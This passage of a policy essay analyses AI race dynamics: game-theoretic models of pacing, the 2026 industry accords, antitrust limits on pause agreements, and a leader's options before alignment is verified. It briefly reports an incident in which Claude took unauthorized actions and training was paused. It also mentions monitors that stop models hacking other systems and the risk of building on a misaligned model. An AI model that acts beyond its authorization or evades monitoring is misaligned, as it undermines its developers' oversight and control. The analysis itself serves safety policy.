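Here λ is the effective hazard, meaning the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as unattractive as the real, changing risk does, and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Suppose profits grow by 20% a year when both companies race (α − β = 20%) and safety research moves at half of full speed. Pacing then cuts growth to 10% a year, and it is worthwhile if racing carries a hazard of at least 10% a year. If safety research moved at 80% of full speed, a hazard of 4% a year would be enough.

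Whether the companies will actually pace depends on how dangerous racing is:

- If the danger is low, they race, and lasting restraint between level companies is impossible.
- At intermediate levels, racing and pacing can each sustain themselves, so each company does what it expects the other to do.
- If the danger is high, pacing sustains itself and racing doesn't.

In the middle range, public statements like Amodei's and Altman's could make a difference because they change what each company expects. The companies in the model care only about their own profits, so any concern real companies have for the rest of humanity would make pacing easier.

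The model is less encouraging for a leader that wants to stay ahead, because its rival keeps racing until the two are level. A leader that paces its development will therefore usually lose its lead. It doesn't have to make a side payment, but it gives the laggard a chance to catch up, which may be worth more than a payment.

Pacing also depends on each company seeing what the other has built. Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where new capabilities stay hidden, and earn nothing, until a company deploys them. The longer the lag between developing a capability and deploying it, the larger the lead a company can gain before its rival responds. A company that secretly raced for six months while its rival advanced at half speed would gain three months of full-speed work. Over a year it would gain six months, more than the usual gap between the top American companies. Embedded evaluators could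 shorten the time before rivals find out if they could report on unreleased models, which is the strongest argument for Amodei's first step.

### What the companies have signed

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or other senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

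- systems that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and prevent it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those systems work and whether the company fixes the problems they find;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The Accord mentions that laws might follow but creates no regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

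The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that it was signed by six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

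As reported, neither document has a leading company giving a lagging one money, chips or model access in return for restraint. The companies all took on the same duties. If they got anything from the White House, it was probably a lower chance of stricter rules, since Trump had rejected calls for regulation two weeks earlier and now had a voluntary alternative. Nvidia could have put real pressure on developers that ignored the standards by refusing to supply them, but the four layers don't include this.

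The Accord could still help companies pace one another by making their internal capabilities less secret. But its auditors report to each company's own board, and for Fudenberg and Koh's model to apply, a rival would also have to learn the auditors' findings.

### Would the Accord slow the race?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) concludes that leading companies would not bring rivals along without a treaty. His model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Reaching the second AI earlier improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one company destroys what all three have.

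When the companies race, they get through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the single rule that is best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the risk would be about 4%. The Accord sets no such rule. It may improve safety work, but each company still gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Gan also tests a much stronger safety requirement than any in the Accord. If every company spends 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk falls only to about 54%.

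Most of the pressure to race comes from wanting to win. At the racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.083, which lowers the total risk by about eight percentage points when that risk is small. Impatience and the fact that each company bears only part of the danger it creates would explain refusing the month only if it reduced the hazard by 0.0075 or less, so the desire to win must explain the rest.

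In Gan's model, a single company that adopts the slower pace achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. This counts against relying on example alone. The result is also less hopeful than Fudenberg and Koh's, partly because companies in Gan's model choose one level of research for the whole period, so they can't threaten to speed up later if a rival exceeds the slower pace.

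The exact numbers deserve little weight. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies spend half their computing power on research. The common rule is also far more drastic than the word "pacing" suggests. By Gan's formula for arrival times, stretching 18 months to 69 requires cutting research from 50% of computing power to about 0.06%. Halving research to 25% would add only about four months, because computing power keeps growing.

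Gan finds one way to reach the slower pace without a speed limit. If every company published its findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they release.

### What competition law may forbid

An agreement between competitors to develop products more slowly may be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds outright, or "per se", such as agreements to limit output.

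Felstead's analysis suggests that the legal risk rises with how firmly the companies commit themselves.

| Form of coordination | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself to slow down | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company contracts with the same auditor, whose tests can trigger pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test can restrict another's output |
| Companies agree with one another to pause | High, because a court could condemn the agreement outright |
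| A law orders every company to stop at a certain threshold | Low, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

The features that would make a pause credible, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for leaving, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement. Safety may not be an accepted defence. When an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic and falls on people outside the market, but a company's lawyers would be reluctant to rely on that, because losing could mean paying three times the damages.

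Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, in a federal court in California. Their complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies almost entirely on public statements. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and alleges that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", according to Stan. The court has not yet decided whether these statements amount to an agreement. But the case shows why saying "we will slow if you do" is legally awkward, because a rival's reply of "then we will" is enough to make it look like a contract.

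Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Setting an example and lobbying for a law are therefore much safer legally than exchanging promises.

### What government permission would change

Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. They may both be right, since different kinds of cooperation carry different legal risks. Companies can probably share ways to test a model with little legal risk, but agreeing when to release one is much closer to limiting output. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room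 for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

The mildest form of permission would be guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal competition law. They could say that they would judge certain safety agreements under the rule of reason, or they could review a particular plan in advance. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many welcomed guidance. One noted that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Guidance would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but it wouldn't stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, such as those in *Buist*, from suing.

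An exemption passed by Congress could protect companies from those lawsuits too, but it has powerful opponents. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal view, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the regulation could keep out new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

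Their suspicion is reasonable, especially of a company in the lead. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Equal limits on speed would tend to preserve its lead, and smaller competitors would have to accept terms they had not negotiated. An exemption would be easier to defend if it covered only specified safety measures, expired on a fixed date and required the companies to publish their agreement.

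An exemption would also permit restraint without requiring it. A law that set the same limits for every developer would make an agreement unnecessary and end each company's fear that its American rivals would press ahead. It could bind a reluctant American company that was behind, without anyone having to pay it to comply, but Chinese developers would remain free to continue. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

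## What can a leader do if its lead runs out before alignment is verified?

Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and needs nine months of safety work to verify that its newest model is aligned. It has no agreement with the rival, and no law is slowing either of them. Because a six-month lead does not always allow a six-month halt, the developer could be more than four months short of the time it needs, or have three months to spare, rather than being exactly three months short.

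### How long can the leader halt?

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, distinguishes catch-up time, which is how long the leader could halt before the laggard caught up, from lag, which is how long ago the leader was where the laggard is now. The two can differ because the laggard's speed may change once the leader stops.

In Gan's model, a laggard advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning what it picks up from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the laggard approaches a halted leader. If the laggard's own research runs at a steady speed, the catch-up time is

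T = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts.

For example, suppose both developers have been advancing by one unit a month, and the leader stops when it is six units ahead. If the laggard has been getting 80% of its progress from the leader, diffusion at first closes about 13% of the gap each month, and the laggard catches up in 12 months. If all its progress has come from its own research, it catches up in six.

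Gan's full model adds growing computing power and AI that speeds up AI research. The leader halts when its AI can automate machine-learning engineering. The laggard is six months behind in every row of the table.

| Share of the laggard's progress that comes from the leader | Catch-up time | Compared with nine months of safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months | 3.0 months to spare |
| 61% | 9.1 months | Just enough |
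| 41% | 7.6 months | 1.4 months short |
| None | 6.0 months | 3.0 months short |
| None, with as much computing power as the leader | 4.4 months | 4.6 months short |

A laggard with as much computing power as the leader catches up in less than six months because it has more chips than the leader had at the same stage. By Gan's formula, a leader facing this rival would need a lead of about 20 months to halt for nine months.

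The 12-month figure is a judgment by the AI Futures Project that a rival four to eight months behind would need roughly a year to catch up. Gan started from that figure and worked out how much diffusion it implied. It may be about right for China, which relies partly on distillation and foreign chips. But an American company's nearest rival is usually another American company that can buy similar chips, so the company in the lead may have much less time.

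A leader that is overtaken can sometimes regain its lead. In Gan's main scenario, a leader that pauses for 36 months loses its lead after 12 but still finishes first, because the rival has nobody to copy once it is in front and its own research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's. In that case, losing the lead is a disaster only if the rival can do something decisive while it is briefly ahead. A rival with research as good as the leader's would be much harder to overtake again.

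### The options

The table below assumes a rival that keeps pace entirely through its own research, so the leader can halt for six months, three months less than it needs.

| Option | Time gained beyond six months | What has to be true | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue on partial evidence | None | The unfinished checks would have found nothing serious | The leader builds on a misaligned system |
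| Halt alone | None | Six months of work removes most of the danger | A less careful rival takes the lead |
| Slow down and move staff and chips to safety | Up to about five months of work saved | Extra people and chips speed the work up | Some of the work can't be hurried |
| Lengthen the lead through security or export limits | Three months, if the rival's research slows by a third | The rival needs something that others can withhold | The limits take effect too late |
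| Publish the danger and ask government to act | None until rules take effect, then possibly a lot | The evidence convinces officials quickly | Officials do nothing, or restrain only the leader |
| Make a last offer to the rival | Three months or more | Both sides can afford to check compliance | The rival waits for the lead to run out |
| Share safety methods or join another project | None | Whoever gets ahead uses the methods | The rival ignores them |

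### Finishing the work sooner

The safety work would take nine months at the leader's present rate. In Gan's model, a developer racing at full speed spends 50% of its computing power on making AI more capable and 5% on safety. Half of its safety progress needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the share spent on safety. Quadrupling that share would make safety research 1.5 times as fast, so the work would take six months instead of nine.

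If the leader halted and put the whole 55% into safety, the work would take only about 4.2 months, less than the shortest catch-up time in Gan's results. But Gan assumed these returns instead of estimating them, and real safety work may not speed up so easily. Retraining a model takes time regardless of how many people are on the project, and engineers who build models may not be good at finding faults in them.

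The leader could also slow down without stopping. If both developers kept a steady pace, the leader would stay ahead for nine months at a third of its rival's speed, or for a year at half. But its newest model would keep changing, so it might have to repeat some of the checks.

When a leader slows down also matters. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (Clymer, 2025) sets out a plan for an imaginary responsible company a few months from the frontier. The company would advance as fast as it could until AI made its software research about three times as fast. Clymer thinks that models before that point are probably not capable enough to cause an extreme catastrophe, and that slowing down earlier is unlikely to make anyone else slow down. At some point after reaching that threshold, the company should probably slow down a lot.

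A late slowdown also benefits from better AI assistance. In Clymer's example, AI makes safety research ten times as fast for eight months, which would amount to over six years of progress. At that speed, the leader's nine months of work would take less than one month. But the leader would be relying on systems it hadn't yet verified. Clymer therefore wants companies to prepare early by improving how they log what AI agents do, oversee their research and judge its quality.

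In Gan's model, a unilateral pause works best right at the start if the period that follows would take 18 months at full speed, but almost 15 months in if that period would take 36 months. The model doesn't include any speedup of safety research from more capable AI, which is Clymer's main reason for waiting.

### What companies did in late 2026

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. Researchers who normally work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, worked on safeguards and security instead. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job, so the slowdown had a test for ending it. OpenAI also paused training, and Fortune (2026) reports that both companies arranged for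 METR to review what had gone wrong.

In November Anthropic slowed down again, this time without an incident to prompt it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work. It also paused model launches, and it will wait 14 days before using any frontier-advancing model for capability research.

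The AI Futures Project estimated how much these measures would delay more powerful AI. Lifland gives these medians:

| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The estimate for the 14-day wait assumes that the wait applies the whole time AI is taking over AI research. All the figures are very uncertain.

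By the same modelling, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the delayed training run can probably start with better methods. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Both views could be right, because a company can lose customers by releasing a model late even if the delay hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives.

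A delay that barely postpones dangerous capabilities also uses up little of the leader's lead, and the company gets useful work done if staff spend those six weeks on security and alignment. But the delay does almost nothing for a leader that needs three more months before the next dangerous model exists. A 60- to 90-day wait could provide most or all of that time if every rival observed it. If only the leader waited, it would lose that much of its six-month lead.

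### Lengthening the lead

Better security slows diffusion, and export limits slow a rival's own research. In Gan's main scenario, halving diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the rival's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. Security adds no time against a rival that learns nothing from the leader. That rival's research would have to slow by a third to raise the catch-up time from six months to nine.

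A company can improve its own security, but only governments can restrict chips. Restrictions on new chips also leave the rival with those it already has. Neither measure is likely to work fast enough if the leader starts when only six months of its lead remain. Clymer recommends preparing strong security years ahead, since some of it depends on new chip features and help from government agencies. Clymer also favours measures that other developers can adopt, because thieves will target whichever company is easiest to steal from.

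### Publishing the danger

A leader that has found a serious fault in its model could publish the evidence and ask the government to restrain all developers. If the government stopped all American developers, only the leader's lead over China would matter, and that lead may be longer. If China also depended heavily on American research, it could take even longer to catch up.

Officials would need to believe the evidence and act within months. After the incidents of summer 2026, the White House and the companies settled for a voluntary accord. Clymer argues that a company makes its warnings more credible by giving up its own position, since officials might otherwise suspect a company that is behind of just wanting to slow down the leader. Halting first would also help a leader counter the suspicion that it wants rules to protect its lead.

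One reader of Clymer's plan estimated that if the leading company shut down and announced that its AI had done something extremely dangerous, there was perhaps a 15% chance that the other major developers would listen. The reader expected them to ignore a trailing company that did the same. These are guesses, but they suggest that the leader should publish such a warning while it is still ahead.

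### Making a last offer

If the leader makes a last offer, the rival can get better terms by waiting for the lead to disappear. But the leader needs only three more months, so it can ask for much less than a long treaty.

Even a short agreement has to deter cheating. Gan argues that this gets harder the longer any joint halt lasts, because both sides keep adding chips and a secret programme that starts later needs less time to catch up. In Gan's main scenario, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the halt to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two, although the visible gap stays the same. Inspectors who need ten months to detect a secret programme would be quick enough at the start but too slow a year later.

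Gan uses a simple game to work out how long an agreement can hold. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats and the other doesn't respond, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country resumes development and both get 1.0. A country therefore gains nothing on average by cheating if the chance of timely discovery is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

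As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to find cheating faster to keep the chance of timely discovery at 32%, which raises the cost of monitoring. Neither country will accept a monitoring cost above the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. At the monitoring cost Gan chose, the agreement can hold only while the catch-up time is at least 6.9 months. In the main scenario, that is until month 18.9, which leaves ample time for nine months of safety work.

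The leader in the example has a catch-up time of six months, so at this cost no agreement would hold even at the start. If monitoring cost half as much, the minimum catch-up time would fall to about 3.4 months, and by Gan's formulas an agreement could last about 11 months, long enough for the leader to finish verifying alignment. Work on cheaper inspections, done well before the offer, could determine whether the offer is worth making.

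Other changes to the main scenario also move the date:

- If each side needed a month to resume development, the agreement would hold only until month 14.8.
- If the laggard had to match the leader's safety research, it would hold until month 25.5.
- If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, it would hold until month 10.9.

An agreement can be useful even if it won't last nine months. If the laggard gets 41% of its progress from the leader, cooperation holds for only 2.5 months at Gan's monitoring cost. But a laggard that started cheating then would need another 6.9 months to catch up, so the leader would stay ahead for about 9.4 months in total, compared with 7.6 if it had halted alone.

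The threat to resume development also has to be credible. If the leader thinks a race would carry an 80% risk of catastrophe, it would do better to stay paused than to resume development when a rival cheats. In Gan's model with these risks, the threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4. So a leader that has already done some of its safety work can make a more credible threat.

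Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrations, so the dates aren't forecasts. The game also leaves out the risk that inspections reveal military and commercial secrets, which would make agreements harder to reach.

### Helping someone else to build it safely

If nothing else works, the leader can let its rival overtake it and try to make the rival's AI safer. Clymer describes a version that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has called "self-immolation": a company stops advancing and puts its people and chips into safety research and advocacy.

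Clymer would always choose a coordinated pause if one is plausible. Otherwise, the company should step aside if a rival is likely to overtake it decisively, and keep going if it is still among the leaders, because it can quit later. The leader in the example would be level with its rival after six months, so on this advice it should probably continue. Clymer is not confident in this part of the plan. A company could also easily use the option of quitting later as an excuse never to quit.

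Sharing safety methods could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe if the rival used them. Gan simulates a 12-month halt by the leader, after which both countries develop AI to the end and neither can prevent a disaster caused by the other's AI. The simulated risk of catastrophe is 94% if the rival does half as much safety research as the leader would at full speed. It falls to 62% if the rival matches the leader's full-speed level, and to 47% if the rival stays at half that level but adopts half of the leader's safety progress. The nine months of work would therefore have limited value if the developer that ended up in front ignored it.

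A rival is most likely to adopt alignment methods that don't slow its models down. Joining the rival's project could help with the methods that do, since the leader's researchers could apply them directly. The researchers would have more say over how the rival used these methods if they negotiated before the lead was gone.

### Why a leader might deploy anyway

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. But a leader that has done six of its nine months of work when a rival is about to catch up will have only partial evidence about whether it can.

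Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the danger won't hold it back. This is the model behind the Suicide Region, in which developers deploy at an expected loss. For a developer choosing between deploying first and letting its rival do so, the payoffs are

Deploy first: π(1 − S)V − (1 − π)D − I

Let the rival deploy: πSV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of the prize. As before, S is the second developer's share, π the chance that the system is safe, D the damage if it isn't and I the cost of deployment. The expected damage, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when the developer compares them.

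A worse catastrophe makes more deployments irrational for the world without making either developer wait. In the matchmaker example (I = 10, S = 0.2, D = 100 and π = 0.7), the region ran from about 24 to 71. If the damage were ten times as large, the top of the region would rise to about 554, but each developer would still want to deploy first at any value above 24.

This result depends on the rival's system being exactly as dangerous as the leader's. If the rival's system had an 80% chance of being safe instead of 70%, the leader would deploy first only if the prize were worth more than 50. If the chance were 60%, the leader would deploy no matter how small the prize was. Most developers probably think they are more careful than their rivals, and a developer that thinks this can therefore justify deploying almost anything.

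Tan also assumes that the rival will press ahead if the leader doesn't. Suppose the prize is worth 50, deploying now is worth −12 to the leader, and letting the rival deploy is worth −23. If both waited until π reached 0.9 and then had an even chance of being first, the leader's expected payoff would be 7.5. The leader should therefore wait if it thinks there is at least a 36% chance that the rival will wait too. If the damage were ten times as large, a 5% chance would be enough. So the size of the catastrophe does matter, as long as waiting has some chance of preventing it.

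This helps reconcile Tan with Abraham and colleagues, who found that a large enough shared danger can support mutual restraint. Tan says the two models describe different moments, since Abraham and colleagues look at countries deciding whether to race and Tan looks at developers already racing. A leader still months ahead is somewhere in between. It can use that time to learn whether its rival would wait, because the rival can't yet deploy an equivalent system.

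Finally, Tan assumes that coming second is worth almost nothing. The region shrinks as second place becomes more valuable, and in the example it disappears once the second developer gets about 43% of the prize. If Fearon is right that a nuclear power could resist coercion by a more advanced rival, second place would be worth more to states than Tan assumes.

Tan predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race. The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are only weak evidence against this, because both companies kept competing.

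### Is any slowdown better than none?

If making superintelligence safe will take many years, as the AI Futures Project believes, even a few months of slowdown are worth having. But Anthropic has argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe. PC Gamer reports that Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to stop training models that crossed certain danger thresholds.

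Gan's simulations suggest that what a leader can do depends on how it uses the time. In each case below, the rival keeps racing and the danger ends when the first country finishes.

| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% |
| Halts for 12 months and moves research computing power to safety | 29% |
| Halts for 12 months and gives all its computing power to customers | 71% |
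| Spends 5% of its computing power on research and 25% on safety | 41% |
| Does research only with models that are some months old | 87% |
| Slows down whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% |

The last two policies make the leader's own AI safer but raise the total risk. They slow the leader mostly near the end, when its models are most capable, and give the rival time to build equally dangerous ones. The rule about older models resembles Amodei's proposed waiting period, so a long wait for only the leader, or only American companies, could backfire. Anthropic's 14-day wait is probably too short to do much harm.

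But these policies come out worse than racing only if the first country to finish is assumed to be able to end the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, the risk is 99% in a full-speed race, 97% with older models and 99% with a risk ceiling. The badly designed slowdowns are then nearly useless instead of harmful, and even a halt put to its best use lowers the risk only to 94% unless the rival improves its safety too.

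A leader can also waste a halt by stopping too early, because what it learns may not apply to later models. The chips that accumulate during the halt will make progress faster when it restarts. For a leader with nine months of work and six months to do it in, halting makes most sense if the people, computing power, tests and criteria for resuming are ready on the first day.
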